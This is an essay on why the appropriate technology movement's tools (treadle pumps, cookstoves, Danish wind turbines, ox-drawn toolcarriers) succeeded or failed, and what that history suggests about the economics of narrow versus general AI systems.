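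The toolcarrier did better when farmers rearranged their fields to suit it. An international research centre in India laid out crops on broad raised beds, with furrows between them for the wheels and the oxen, and cut working time by 43% compared with traditional tools on flat land. In Brazil, a system of ridges that collected rainwater cut the time needed to prepare a hectare with a pair of oxen from 28 hours to 7. Lal thought such systems could make a toolcarrier worthwhile on 2 or 3 hectares. But a farmer would then have to adopt an unfamiliar way of farming as well as an expensive machine.

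Combining the jobs also caused practical problems. A farmer who had attached the plough had no cart until he converted the machine. If the frame broke, every job stopped, whereas a farmer with separate tools could still use his plough and cart if his seeder broke. The frame had to be strong enough for the heaviest task, so the oxen pulled unnecessary weight during light ones. Farmers could often buy a separate plough, seeder and cart for the same money or less.

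The project continued for decades partly because the people judging it would not have to buy the toolcarriers. A toolcarrier could perform well on a research station with large fields, trained operators and a workshop nearby. Polak recalled meeting a young engineer designing a toolcarrier for Africa who had no idea what it would cost. Starkey argued that discussing failures more openly and involving farmers more in the research could have prevented repeated disappointments.

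#### Why the general-purpose engine succeeded

Poor farmers do not always prefer tools with one use. The small diesel engine that displaced the treadle pump is a general-purpose machine. Biggs and Justice describe people in South and Southeast Asia using single-cylinder engines to drive pumps, boats, threshers, grain mills and road vehicles. The same kind of engine powers the two-wheel tractor, which closely resembles the toolcarrier but has an engine in place of oxen. A person steers it from behind and can attach a plough or a trailer. Bangladesh had about 200 of these tractors in 1977 and 420,000 in 2011.

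The difference is in which part could be shared between jobs. The engine is an expensive part of a motor pump or a thresher, so an owner who can move it from one to the other avoids buying a second. In ox farming, the expensive power source is the oxen, which could already pull any implement, so the toolcarrier added only a shared frame. Lal cited an estimate that halving the cost of the machinery would reduce the rental price of the whole outfit, including oxen and driver, by only about 27%.

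Engine owners also did not need large farms, because they sold water, ploughing and transport to their neighbours, which kept the engine in use for more of the year. A general tool is therefore most attractive when its jobs share something expensive and its owner can find enough work for it. AI resembles the engine more than the toolcarrier in this respect, because pre-training is very expensive and one foundation model can serve many uses.

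### Cookstoves in the laboratory and the kitchen

The improved cookstove was one of the movement's most popular projects. Hundreds of millions of households cook over open fires or simple stoves that burn wood, dung or charcoal. The smoke damages lungs, and collecting or buying fuel takes time and money. An improved stove encloses the fire so that more heat reaches the pot, and may have a chimney to carry smoke outside. India's government distributed more than 30 million of these stoves in a national programme that began in the 1980s.

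The economists Rema Hanna, Esther Duflo and Michael Greenstone (2016) tested the idea in *Up in Smoke*, a randomised trial in the Indian state of Odisha. They worked with Gram Vikas, a local charity that was already planning to build stoves there. The stove was made mostly of mud, with a chimney and two openings for pots. It cost about $12.50, but households supplied mud and labour and paid only about $0.75 towards a mason's wages.

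The trial covered about 2,600 households in 44 villages. Public lotteries in each village decided which households got a stove first and which had to wait. Because the order was random, the two groups should have been alike on average at the start, so later differences could be attributed to the stove. The researchers followed families for up to four years. They measured carbon monoxide in people's breath, which shows recent exposure to smoke, tested lung function, and asked about illness and fuel.

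Exposure to smoke fell in the first year, but the effect then disappeared. The researchers found no improvement in lung function or health and no reduction in fuel use. This was largely because many families kept cooking over their old fires, and those who used the new stove often failed to clean the chimney or repair cracks. As stoves broke down, their owners used them even less.

A laboratory test could not have revealed this, because technicians maintain a stove and use it correctly. The result does not show that every improved stove is useless, since this one needed regular maintenance and its main benefit was better health, which a family might not notice for years. Many rural households also gathered their wood for free, so using less of it would not have saved them money.

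Charcoal stoves in Kenyan cities offered a more obvious reward, because people there were already paying for charcoal every week. In the early 1980s Kenyan artisans began making the ceramic jiko, a metal stove with a clay lining that holds in heat. It looked and worked much like the metal stove people already had. Development organisations helped refine the design and train producers, but ordinary workshops made and sold the stoves. Competition brought the price down to a few dollars. By the mid-1990s more than half of urban households in Kenya had a jiko, according to Daniel Kammen's *Cookstoves for the Developing World* (1995).

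Susanna Berkouwer and Joshua Dean (2022) measured how much a later, more efficient Kenyan stove saved its users. In *Credit, Attention, and Externalities in the Adoption of Energy Efficient Technologies by Low-Income Households*, they ran an experiment with about 1,000 households in Nairobi. The stove, made in a Kenyan factory and sold in shops for about $40, reduced spending on charcoal by 39%. The saving matched engineers' predictions and was worth $237 over the stove's expected two-year life.

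Even so, households were willing to pay only $12 for the stove on average. Drawing their attention to the savings made no difference, but offering them a loan more than doubled what they would pay. People evidently wanted the stove but could not raise the cash, much like the farmers who bought the thinnest treadle pump. A subsidy can help people get a tool, but they will keep using it only if it is worth the trouble. Cash was hardly a barrier for the Odisha families, whose stove was nearly free, and most of them still did not use it consistently.

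### Danish wind turbines

After oil prices jumped in 1973, several governments paid for research on wind power. Most experts expected large machines to produce the cheapest electricity. The United States gave much of the work to NASA and aerospace companies, which built experimental turbines of up to 3.2 megawatts. West Germany built Growian, a 3-megawatt machine with two blades and a rotor 100 metres across. It had structural problems, ran for only about 420 hours between 1983 and 1987, and was then scrapped.

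Matthias Heymann (1998), in *Signs of Hubris*, put government spending on wind research between 1975 and 1988 at about $427 million in the United States, $103 million in West Germany and $19 million in Denmark. Yet Danish companies came to lead the industry, with turbines that were at first less than a hundredth the size of West Germany's Growian turbine.

The small Danish wind turbines followed an older design, a 200-kilowatt turbine that the engineer Johannes Juul had built at Gedser and that ran from 1957 to 1967. It had three blades that faced the wind, turned at a nearly constant speed and had brakes at the tips to stop the rotor in an emergency. In the mid-1970s Christian Riisager, a carpenter, built a similar 22-kilowatt turbine and began selling copies. Opponents of nuclear power promoted small turbines and shared designs for them. Makers of farm equipment, tanks and irrigation systems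 then entered the business, including Vestas, Nordtank and Bonus.

Raghu Garud and Peter Karnøe (2003) compared Danish and American efforts to build wind turbines in *Bricolage Versus Breakthrough*. "Bricolage" means making do with what is at hand. Danish builders used heavy, simple parts, watched what broke and then made the next model a little larger. American engineers tried for a breakthrough with light, aerodynamically advanced designs, which proved much less reliable. Garud and Karnøe argue that the Danes succeeded because builders, owners, testers and officials kept learning from one another.

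Three Danish institutions made this learning possible. The government opened a test station for small turbines at the Risø research laboratory in 1978. From 1979 it paid buyers 30% of the cost of a turbine, but only for models the station had approved. Manufacturers therefore had to show their designs to Risø's engineers, who saw everyone's mistakes and could share the fixes. Small companies could meet the station's standards because these started out modest and became stricter as the engineers learned more.

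The third institution was the association that turbine owners founded in 1978. Every month it published its members' figures on output and breakdowns for each model, so buyers could see which turbines worked and manufacturers could not hide a bad record. Owners also pressed for safer brakes after storms wrecked some early machines. Many turbines belonged to groups of neighbours, who had a direct interest in reliability because they shared the cost and sold the electricity to the grid.

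The government reduced the investment subsidy in steps and ended it in 1989. By then the turbines had improved greatly. The Danish Wind Industry Association credits the 55-kilowatt models of 1980–81 with cutting the cost of wind power by about half. When generous tax credits set off a wind boom in California, Danish manufacturers had years of experience to draw on, and by 1986 they had about half the market. But the industry owed much to public policy. When the federal tax credits expired at the end of 1985, orders collapsed, and Vestas became insolvent in 1986 before new owners revived it.

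The small machines had an advantage because builders could make many of them and so find and correct faults cheaply, whereas a fault in Growian stopped the whole project. This history does not prove that state research on large turbines must fail, or that Danish officials had foreseen the outcome. Denmark's government also paid for two 630-kilowatt turbines at Nibe, which did not lead directly to a commercial product either.

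Manufacturers enlarged the small design step by step, from tens of kilowatts to hundreds and then to megawatts. Vestas now makes an offshore turbine of 15 megawatts with a rotor 236 metres across. It still has three blades facing the wind, but it is five times as powerful as Growian, and only large companies can build, install or finance it. The movement helped to start an industry that changed how countries generate electricity, a larger effect than the treadle pump had. In the process, the movement lost much of the small scale and local control that had attracted many of its members.

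### What the successful tools had in common

The treadle pump, the Kenyan charcoal stoves and the Danish turbines all earned or saved their owners money fairly quickly. Farmers sold vegetables, city families bought less charcoal and turbine owners sold electricity. The person who paid for each of these tools also received the gain. The Odisha stove was meant to improve health later, and the toolcarrier saved a small farmer too little time to repay its cost, so users had no strong reason to look after either one.

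Several producers also competed to make each successful tool, and most could make it with skills and equipment they already had. Competition alone cannot explain the results, because the toolcarrier failed to spread even though engineers produced some 50 designs. Research stations and aid projects decided which of those designs survived. By contrast, a Bangladeshi workshop that made an unpopular pump lost sales, and a Danish company with an unreliable turbine had its record published.

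The treadle pump, the Kenyan jiko and the Danish wind turbine all had outside help that went beyond design. IDE spent years building a dealer network and advertising the pump. Development organisations trained the artisans who made the jiko, and Denmark's government helped customers buy turbines and checked what they were buying. The amount of subsidy mattered less than one might expect. A subsidy of half the price of a treadle pump had produced sales of 7,000 a year. By the early 1990s, Bangladesh's manufacturers, most of them independent of IDE, were making about 20 times that number each year.

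These conditions tended to occur together, so a handful of cases cannot show which was essential. Better marketing might have sold more toolcarriers, for example, but it would not have given their buyers larger farms. Low cost and quick returns also did not protect a tool from competitors for long. Farmers bought the treadle pump because it was the cheapest good way to water a small field, and many gave it up when a small engine became affordable.

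## Why the movement declined

Observers disagree about when the appropriate technology movement ended. Real Life's *Appropriate Measures* reports that more than 1,000 organisations worked on its principles by the early 1980s. The political theorist Langdon Winner, in *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), dated its end to the early evening of 4 November 1980, when it became clear that Ronald Reagan had won the presidency. Within months, he wrote, the subject had vanished from conferences, news reports and university programmes. Polak, writing in 2010, thought the movement had died only ten years earlier, but he was describing aid work in poor countries, where donors lost patience more slowly. The Dutch group TOOL closed, and Appropriate Technology International lost its funding from the US Congress.

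Critics and supporters have offered five main explanations for the movement's decline. Several could be true at once, and one that fits the sudden change in Washington may not fit the slow loss of donors abroad. Each has a different implication for a campaign for narrow AI.

### Designers who ignored price and demand

Polak blamed the movement's leaders, whom he called "well-intentioned tinkerers". He thought the movement had needed entrepreneurs who designed for a market, starting with the price a poor customer can pay and developing a tool that can sell at that price. The movement's engineers too often started with the technical problem instead. They produced thousands of tools that worked but cost too much, and donors who saw little practical effect stopped funding the work. Polak wanted design schools to teach "the ruthless pursuit of affordability" and praised new courses at Stanford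 and MIT.

The toolcarrier and the treadle pump fit this explanation well, but a low price was not always enough. Most families in Odisha did not use their nearly free stoves consistently. Polak's advice covers demand as well as price, so a designer who followed it might have discovered this problem by asking cooks what they wanted. The Nairobi families wanted their stove but could not raise the cash, so they needed a loan more than a new design.

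Denmark is harder to reconcile with Polak's view. He treated the toolcarrier's dependence on donors as a sign of failure, yet Danish turbine buyers relied on a government subsidy for ten years before the industry could manage without it. His explanation also does not account for the speed of the American collapse, since solar heaters did not suddenly become worse value in November 1980.

Polak's explanation implies that campaigners for narrow AI should start with buyers who have a particular job they need done and a known budget, because grants for new narrow models would otherwise produce many that nobody uses.

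### Better devices and political power

Winner thought the movement had misunderstood how societies change. He called its view the "better mousetrap" theory, after a saying often attributed to Ralph Waldo Emerson that the world will make a path to the door of anyone who builds a better mousetrap. Members of the movement built solar houses and windmills partly as demonstrations. They expected other people to see these, send away for the plans and build their own, until the country no longer needed nuclear power stations. This is why the movement put so much effort into manuals, catalogues and demonstration sites.

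Winner objected that powerful organisations already controlled the direction of energy, farming and industry, and that the movement had no strategy for overcoming their resistance. For example, he reported that oil companies had bought smaller firms working on solar cells. According to a 1980 book that Varma cites, oil companies held six of the seven outstanding patents in this field. She argues that the companies had little reason to promote an alternative to oil while oil was so profitable.

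Winner traced this neglect of politics to the American movement's origins. Around 1970, many radicals who had found protest dangerous or discouraging turned to roof gardens, solar collectors and windmills. In May 1978 he visited the New Earth Exposition in Boston, where at least a dozen exhibitors offered wood-burning stoves and others promoted hot tubs, racing bicycles and meditation. Hardly any political groups exhibited, apart from environmental and anti-nuclear campaigners. The movement relied on sympathetic officials in the Department of Energy and other agencies, and it lost its audience when Reagan's appointees replaced them. In a 1993 article, the historian Carroll Pursell similarly concluded that the American movement had not established itself firmly enough in institutions to survive the withdrawal of political support.

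Dickson's magazine essay *The Politics of Alternative Technology* (1981), which shares its title with his earlier book, applied the argument to poor countries. He wrote that companies in rich countries preferred to export advanced equipment because small-scale equipment earned them much lower profits. Research on local needs received very little money compared with mainstream research. By then the movement's ideas had become respectable. The World Bank had begun to support techniques that used local resources, the American company Grumman was making solar heaters for India, and Ford was working on a car for poor countries. Dickson thought such institutions were adopting the tools but dropping the demand that workers and consumers control them.

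Governments continued to subsidise conventional equipment, including power stations in the United States and diesel pumps in some Indian states. Winner and Dickson concluded that better designs could not overcome such advantages without political action.

The history of wind power partly supports a political explanation for the decline, since small turbines prospered with government help in Denmark but had almost no opening under Britain's state electricity monopoly. However, political backing could not make poor designs succeed, such as the large American and West German turbines and the toolcarrier. The treadle pump spread without a political campaign, although Bangladesh's restrictions on Chinese engines protected it from its main competitor for several years. Policy seems to have affected whether a workable tool got a fair chance.

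If the same is true of AI, good narrow products will not displace general systems while public policy favours the companies that build general systems. Campaigners would therefore have to change laws and public spending, and be able to defend those changes after an election.

### Techniques that lose at any price

Some of the movement's tools were worse than the alternatives. Winner, who sympathised with its aims, admitted that few of its inventions worked very well. Visitors to demonstration sites often heard that the windmill was under repair and that the solar collector would be running the following week. Research groups declared devices ready that still needed much more testing.

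Economists had a more exact version of this objection. Amartya Sen and Richard Eckaus were among those who compared techniques by how much capital and labour each required. If making one unit of a product requires equipment worth K and labour L, the unit costs rK + wL, where r is the yearly cost of using each pound's worth of equipment and w is the wage. One technique "dominates" another if it needs no more of either input and less of at least one. The dominated technique can never be cheaper, whatever the wage or the cost of capital. Low wages, the usual argument for simple tools in poor countries, therefore do not justify a technique that uses more labour without saving any capital.

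The dispute between Kaldor and Schumacher is an example. A worker with £100 of simple equipment makes one unit a year. A worker with £1,000 of modern equipment makes 20 units on Kaldor's assumption, but only five in the case that favours Schumacher. Dividing the equipment and labour by the output gives the amounts needed per unit. In the table, the assumed cost of using equipment for a year is a fifth of its price, to cover interest and wear.

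| Technique | Equipment per unit | Workers per unit | Cost if labour is free | Cost at £10 a year per worker | Cost at £100 a year per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | £100 | 1 | £20 | £30 | £120 |
| Modern, 20 units per worker | £50 | 0.05 | £10 | £10.50 | £15 |
| Modern, 5 units per worker | £200 | 0.2 | £40 | £42 | £60 |

On Kaldor's assumption, the modern technique needs less capital and less labour per unit than the simple one, so it is cheaper even when labour is free. If modern workers make only five units each, the simple technique uses less capital but more labour, and is cheaper as long as wages are below £25 a year. Schumacher's measure, the cost of equipment per workplace, cannot be used to tell these cases apart, because a modern workplace costs £1,000 in both.

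The test assumes that both techniques make the same product, which is often untrue. Verhoogen (2022) credits Frances Stewart with the insights that an industry usually has only a few techniques available and that better products typically require newer techniques that use more capital. The choice of technique is therefore narrower than simple economic models suggest. For example, a country that wants to export high-quality cloth may have no good way to make it with simple looms.

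Bhalla's case studies suggest that not all appropriate technologies were dominated techniques. The Odisha stove, however, was close to one as families actually used it, because it cost more and needed more upkeep than an open fire and saved no fuel.

The treadle pump is a less clear case. At 1,000–1,300 taka for 0.28 hectares, it cost roughly 3,600–4,600 taka per hectare. A diesel pump cost 9,000–10,000 taka, excluding its well, so the equipment would have cost less per hectare if it watered three hectares or more. It also saved a great deal of labour, though it burned fuel. But a farmer with only a quarter of a hectare would still have had to buy a whole diesel pump. The dominance test compares costs per unit of output, so it can miss the advantage of equipment that comes in small sizes. The treadle pump kept this advantage until engines became smaller and cheaper and more farmers could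 rent them.

A technique can also become inferior because researchers neglect it. Verhoogen cites a 1969 theory by the economists Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz that research tends to improve particular combinations of capital and labour without improving the others. If engineers in rich countries work mainly on machines that save labour, simple techniques may fall behind even though they could have been improved. The research budgets Dickson complained about would then help explain why so many simple tools were inferior. The small Danish turbine was not neglected in this way, and it overtook designs that had looked more advanced.

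A general AI system would dominate a narrow one if it did the same job at least as well with no more computing, data or staff time. The narrow system would then need a lasting subsidy, a restriction on the general one or further research to survive.

### The charge of second-class technology

Many people in poor countries suspected that the movement was offering them something inferior. The Marxist economist Arghiri Emmanuel made this accusation in the title of his 1982 book, *Appropriate or Underdeveloped Technology?* He rejected the advice that countries with many workers and little capital should choose labour-intensive techniques, because he thought technology suited to a poor country's present conditions would help keep it poor.

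*The only way left to it is to set fire*, a commentary by the blogger azaaad on a related essay by Emmanuel, explains the argument using the example of an Indian village that relies on kerosene lamps and firewood. A power grid may look like a poor investment because the villagers have so little money, but electricity could help them become richer. Emmanuel also argued that importing advanced technology cost less than inventing a national alternative, since governments in rich countries had already paid for much of the research. Japan and Italy had benefited from copying. He therefore wanted more investment by multinational companies, which Dickson regarded as a major obstacle to technology that met local needs.

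Varma makes a similar criticism without Emmanuel's economic theory. She notes that even Indian peasants who followed Gandhi were trying to get modern farm equipment, and that ordinary people in poor countries were happy to have electricity, hospitals and modern transport. She calls it ethnocentric to say that they should not want sophisticated goods. She adds that Schumacher's theory, whatever he intended, gave companies an excuse to sell outdated equipment to poor countries.

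The movement's supporters replied that "appropriate" did not mean backward. Willoughby compares a technology to a species adapted to a particular environment. A modern machine may fit its surroundings badly, and people may discover this only after buying it. Akubue (2000), in *Appropriate Technology for Socioeconomic Development in Third World Countries*, argues that poverty and unemployment persisted despite decades of imported advanced technology, while wealth remained concentrated among the elite.

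Some of the movement's supporters came from poorer countries. Ricardo Navarro, who ran an appropriate technology centre in El Salvador, contributed a short article to Dickson's essay. He shared the fear that simple technology could become a new form of exploitation, and thought a technology was appropriate only if it helped to free oppressed people. *Technology For Autonomy And Resistance*, a study of the South American movement, describes activists who built their own networks and adapted the idea to their region. They were short of money, and scientific institutions showed little interest in their work.

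Later research supports the claim that modern technology can fit poor countries badly. *Inappropriate Technology*, a study of agriculture around the world, found that developers of farm technology concentrate on the pests and diseases of rich countries, and that fewer new plant varieties spread between countries whose pests differ. This is a good reason to do more research on local conditions, but not necessarily to prefer simple tools, since a seed that resists African pests might be a very advanced product.

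Buyers' behaviour suggests that the tools' low status was not a decisive obstacle. Many Bangladeshi farmers bought treadle pumps and later switched to engines, which suggests they wanted engines but would use a humbler pump while it was profitable. Farmers also rejected the toolcarrier, although it let them ride instead of walking behind the oxen. Status may have mattered more to the Indian and African delegates who criticised Schumacher at Cambridge, since they were discussing what whole countries should have.

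People who accept a limited AI system because they cannot afford a general one would probably switch once they could afford to. Poorer countries might also resent a campaign that urged them to use limited systems while rich countries used general ones.

### Cheap mainstream products and absorbed ideas

A fifth explanation is that mainstream industry came to meet many of the needs the movement had hoped to serve. Schumacher's argument depended on modern equipment remaining too expensive for villagers, but Chinese diesel engines became affordable in Bangladesh, and mobile phones later did across much of the world. A large industry developed the phones for a mass market, and no village workshop could make them. Yet they were small, increasingly cheap and useful in villages that had never had a landline, and local traders could sell and often repair them.

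Conventional energy also became cheaper. Korhonen (2019), in *Technology in a Post-Growth World*, defends much of the movement's vision and blames its defeat mainly on right-wing governments in the United States and Europe. He adds that lower oil and coal prices made the existing system too cheap and convenient for most people to give up. This helps explain why support for alternative energy did not quickly return after Reagan's election.

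Large companies took over other parts of the movement's programme. Varma reports that the cost of wind power capacity fell from $2,600 per kilowatt in 1981 to $800 in 1998. By then, oil companies such as BP and Shell were investing heavily in alternative energy, and large, centralised businesses were doing what Schumacher had hoped small ones would do. In Britain, early supporters of organic food had wanted small mixed farms that supplied their own areas, but supermarkets wanted uniform produce all year round and imported much of it.

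Personal computers, too, grew partly out of a hope for independence. The historian Andrew Kirk, quoted in Real Life, argues that idealists in the movement failed to see how quickly established institutions could adopt such inventions and use them to grow stronger.

This explanation fits the later history of the treadle pump and the Danish turbine, but both had already succeeded before larger industries overtook or absorbed them. It cannot explain why most of the movement's designs never had many users. Mobile phones also became common in poor countries too late to explain the movement's collapse in the United States in the early 1980s.

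A campaign for narrow AI could lose its purpose in the same way if general models became efficient enough to run on ordinary phones, or if large companies adopted the features it promoted, such as low cost and offline use, without making their systems narrower.

### Whether lasting influence counts as success

Some defenders think it is wrong to judge the movement by its organisations or by sales of its tools. Winner, despite his criticisms, believed it had changed what engineers, planners and consumers considered when they chose a technology. Efficiency, for example, had come to include environmental effects as well as output and cost. In that sense, he wrote, the movement "succeeded admirably". Korhonen credits it with much of the practice of eco-design, the design of products to reduce their environmental harm, and with testing ideas for heating buildings directly with sunlight. He also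 sees it as a forerunner of "frugal innovation", the design of cheap products for people with little money.

Such influence is difficult to measure. Korhonen suggests that personal computers might not exist without the movement, but they also depended on advances in electronics that had little to do with it. The revival of the movement's ideas in economics is easier to trace. Acemoglu (2022), in *The New (More) Inappropriate Technology*, credits Stewart with recognising that technology developed to suit conditions in rich countries might not bring the expected gains to poor ones. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, include this mismatch among the influences on whether firms in poorer countries adopt new techniques. Reviving the movement's diagnosis does not show that its remedies worked. Verhoogen accepts much of the diagnosis but is less convinced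 by the policies proposed in response.

In *A Review of Plausible Criticisms*, a chapter of his 1990 book, Willoughby judged many of the main criticisms of the movement unfounded but accepted that the political ones had some force. These best explain when the movement collapsed in the United States. Price, demand and technical quality better explain why particular tools failed, and cheap mainstream products explain why even a successful tool might not last. No single explanation accounts for both the loss of government support and the decisions of farmers and cooks.

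Whether the movement's influence counts as success depends on what its members wanted. Someone who wanted cleaner electricity could see a 15-megawatt offshore turbine as a success, but someone who wanted villages to control their own power supply could not. Supporters of narrow AI would be divided in the same way. A campaigner who wanted farmers to have a good tool for diagnosing crop diseases might be satisfied with one that ran on a general model, but a campaigner who feared losing control of general AI would have gained very little.

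## Why general AI attracts money and buyers

Small diesel engines spread through rural Bangladesh because one engine could do several jobs and its owner could find enough work for it. General AI has a similar advantage on a much larger scale. Its developers can spread one training bill over many products, reuse skills from one field in another, and sell to customers whose needs they cannot predict. A narrow system can still be cheaper for a task repeated often enough, and that threshold is simple to calculate.

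### One training bill for many products

A developer pays for pre-training once, no matter how many products use the model. If a company spends $500 million on a foundation model and adapts it to 1,000 uses at $20,000 each, it has to earn back $520,000 per use. With only ten uses, it would have to earn back about $50 million from each. A rival that trained an equally capable model for a single use would have to recover the whole $500 million from that use.

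Many tasks, such as recognising crop diseases, do not need such a capable model. Sharing its cost matters most for tasks that need broad ability, such as answering customers' complaints or drafting contracts.

A company with a large fixed cost also has a strong reason to look for more uses for its product, because each one brings in revenue and adds little cost. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is 11 times its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. The company expects to incur about half of the $900.9 billion by the end of 2030. Few single tasks could bring in enough revenue to cover these commitments, so Anthropic needs customers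 in many fields.

General AI has attracted paying customers so far. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion by October, which was less than outsiders had estimated.

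These figures measure revenue, not profit, and do not show that buyers are paying for breadth. A programmer may subscribe to a general model and use it only for code. Anthropic also warned in its filing that its growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*. If it does, the company would still owe money for the computing capacity, so it would look even harder for new uses.

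### Skills that carry over between tasks

What a model learns from one kind of material can improve its work on another. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a translation system could improve by training on very broad collections of text, and that knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering could help it. A translator who does not understand an engineering manual will choose some wrong words.

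The AI researcher Richard Ngo went further in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). People use most of the same mental abilities for most of what they do, and he argued that if many AI systems needed the same abilities, a single combined system would probably be more efficient. He also doubted that every task divides neatly. To write his comments on Drexler's ideas, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, revise it as he went and draw on other things he knew, and he could not see how one system might do the understanding and another the writing.

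Mathematics is a good test of these arguments because it seemed to suit specialised systems. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so a specialised prover can practise on huge numbers of problems and get reliable feedback. One such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, performed at silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, as *LAMP* (2026) recounts. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level with proofs in ordinary language.

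Specialised provers kept improving, and one called Aristotle also reached gold-medal level in 2025. But general models had taken the lead, and developers of specialised provers began comparing their systems with them. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a prover that solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours. The median score in this contest for North American undergraduates was 2 out of 120 that year. The prover's developers presented the result as narrowing the gap with models that reason in natural language. They acknowledged that working in a formal language had greatly reduced performance. The prover solved 80% of one set of advanced algebra problems and 33% of another.

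*LAMP* also cites research finding that specialised provers become less effective in unfamiliar areas of mathematics. This is what one would expect if broad training helps general models handle unfamiliar problems. Some researchers now start with a general model and add specialised parts around it. *LEAP* (2026) connects Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model, to a framework for writing Lean proofs. It compares this system with others, including Hilbert, which paired the same general model with a specialised prover.

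The title of *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) refers to the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods which can use more computing power tend eventually to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a particular problem. Lean remains a narrow program, and general models still use it to check proofs that are too long or too important to take on trust.

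### When a narrow system pays for itself

A buyer who wants software for one task can build a narrow system or adapt a general one. The narrow system usually costs more to set up but less to run, because a large general model performs many more calculations for each answer. Building the narrow system pays when:

**number of uses > (build cost − adaptation cost) ÷ (general cost per use − narrow cost per use)**

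The first bracket is the extra money the buyer spends at the start, and the second is what the buyer saves each time someone uses the system. The formula assumes both systems do the job equally well. If the general system is cheaper to set up and no more expensive to run, the buyer never recovers the extra cost of setting up the narrow one.

Suppose a narrow system costs $500,000 to build and 0.2 cents per use, while a general one costs $20,000 to adapt and 1 cent per use. The narrow system costs $480,000 more at the start and saves 0.8 cents per use, so it breaks even after 60 million uses. If the general system's price falls to 0.3 cents per use, the saving shrinks to 0.1 cents and the break-even point rises to 480 million uses.

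| Uses | Price of general model per use | Total cost, narrow | Total cost, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 cent | $502,000 | $30,000 |
| 200 million | 1 cent | $900,000 | $2,020,000 |
| 200 million | 0.3 cents | $900,000 | $620,000 |

A 70% fall in price has multiplied the break-even point by eight, because that point depends on the difference between the two running costs. Buyers who expect such a fall may decide against a narrow system even when it would pay at today's prices. Those who have already built one will probably keep it, since they cannot recover the $500,000 and each use still costs them less than using the general system.

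Mistakes can matter more than computing costs. Suppose each mistake costs the buyer $10, and the general system makes two per 1,000 uses while the narrow one makes one. Mistakes then add 2 cents to each general use and 1 cent to each narrow use. Even after the price cut, the break-even point would be only about 44 million uses. If the general system made fewer mistakes than the narrow one, the same calculation would favor the general system.

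General AI can also make narrow systems cheaper to build. A developer might distil a large model into a small one, or have a coding agent write most of the software. If this cut the build cost from $500,000 to $100,000, the break-even point after the price cut, ignoring mistakes, would fall from 480 million uses to 80 million. Cheaper general models therefore make narrow systems less necessary but also easier to build, and which effect is larger will depend on the task.

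### Buyers and sellers who cannot predict demand

The formula is easy to use only when the buyer knows how many uses to expect. A company might have ideas for ten features and believe that one will attract 200 million uses and the others none, without knowing which. At the original prices, building ten narrow systems and running the successful one would cost $5.4 million. Adapting a general model to all ten would cost $2.2 million, although a narrow system would have been cheaper for the successful feature alone.

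The company could do better still by starting with the general model and replacing it once it was clear which feature had succeeded. If it switched after 20 million uses, it would spend about $1.3 million in total. General AI has an advantage while people are finding out what they need, and narrow AI may take over some of the work afterwards. But many buyers never reach 60 million uses of any one feature, so they have no reason to switch.

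Breadth also lets a seller earn more from customers who value different services. Suppose one customer would pay $15 a month for translation and $5 for help with programming, while another would pay $5 for translation and $15 for programming help. A company that sells the services separately earns at most $30, by charging $15 for each. If it sells one product that does both for $20, both customers buy it and the company earns $40, without needing to know which customer wants what. With a general model, including the second service also costs the seller very little.

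People use general AI for many kinds of work. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) compared data from several studies and found that about 36% of the use of ChatGPT and of Anthropic's Claude.ai was for work typical of computing and mathematical occupations. The rest was spread over education, the arts, office work, science and many other fields. A company that had built only a programming assistant would have missed most of this demand.

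### Drexler's forecast of separate AI services

Drexler understood the value of broad knowledge but expected the market to favour specialised products. In 2019 AI mostly reached people as separate services, such as translation, image recognition and internet search. He forecast that these would multiply until, together, they could do almost anything, and he called the result "comprehensive AI services". One of the services would develop new ones. A customer would describe a new need, and largely automated tools would build and test a system to meet it under human guidance.

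He therefore saw little incentive to build a general agent that could redesign itself. A collection of services, including one for developing new services, would cover the same range of tasks. Each product would be more efficient without abilities it did not need. An online translator, for example, does not need to be able to develop AI. Developers could also test a stable product with a fixed purpose more thoroughly before releasing it.

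Ngo thought competition would work against this arrangement. Powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified system. He also expected companies to remove people from the process. If a chief executive could not improve on the strategy one AI proposed or the way another carried it out, the company would have no reason to keep the executive.

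The forecast also had a gap, which researchers pointed out a few years later. Drexler wrote just before foundation models became important, and OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 a month after his report came out. A reader of the report could imagine developers training a new system for each job, starting with the easiest, so that automation spread gradually through the economy. But once good performance requires an enormous training run, repeating it for every job is wasteful. If developers instead adapt one foundation model to many jobs, they pay most of the cost of automating a thousand jobs before they automate the first, and the others can follow quickly.

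Companies still sell specialised products, such as coding assistants, translators and medical question-answering services. They also still have a reason to shrink a model to what one job needs, because a smaller model costs less to run. But many of these products are now built on a few foundation models, which only a few companies can afford to train.

AI products in 2026 show much of the variety Drexler expected, but the models underneath them are far less varied. A campaign for narrow AI could therefore greatly increase the number of narrow products without making anyone less dependent on general AI.

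### Why companies turn tools into agents

Tool AI informs or assists a person, who then decides and acts. It can be narrow or general, so the choice between tools and agents is about autonomy rather than breadth. Autonomy and breadth still tend to go together in the market, because an agent that completes a whole job usually needs a wider range of skills than a tool that advises on one step.

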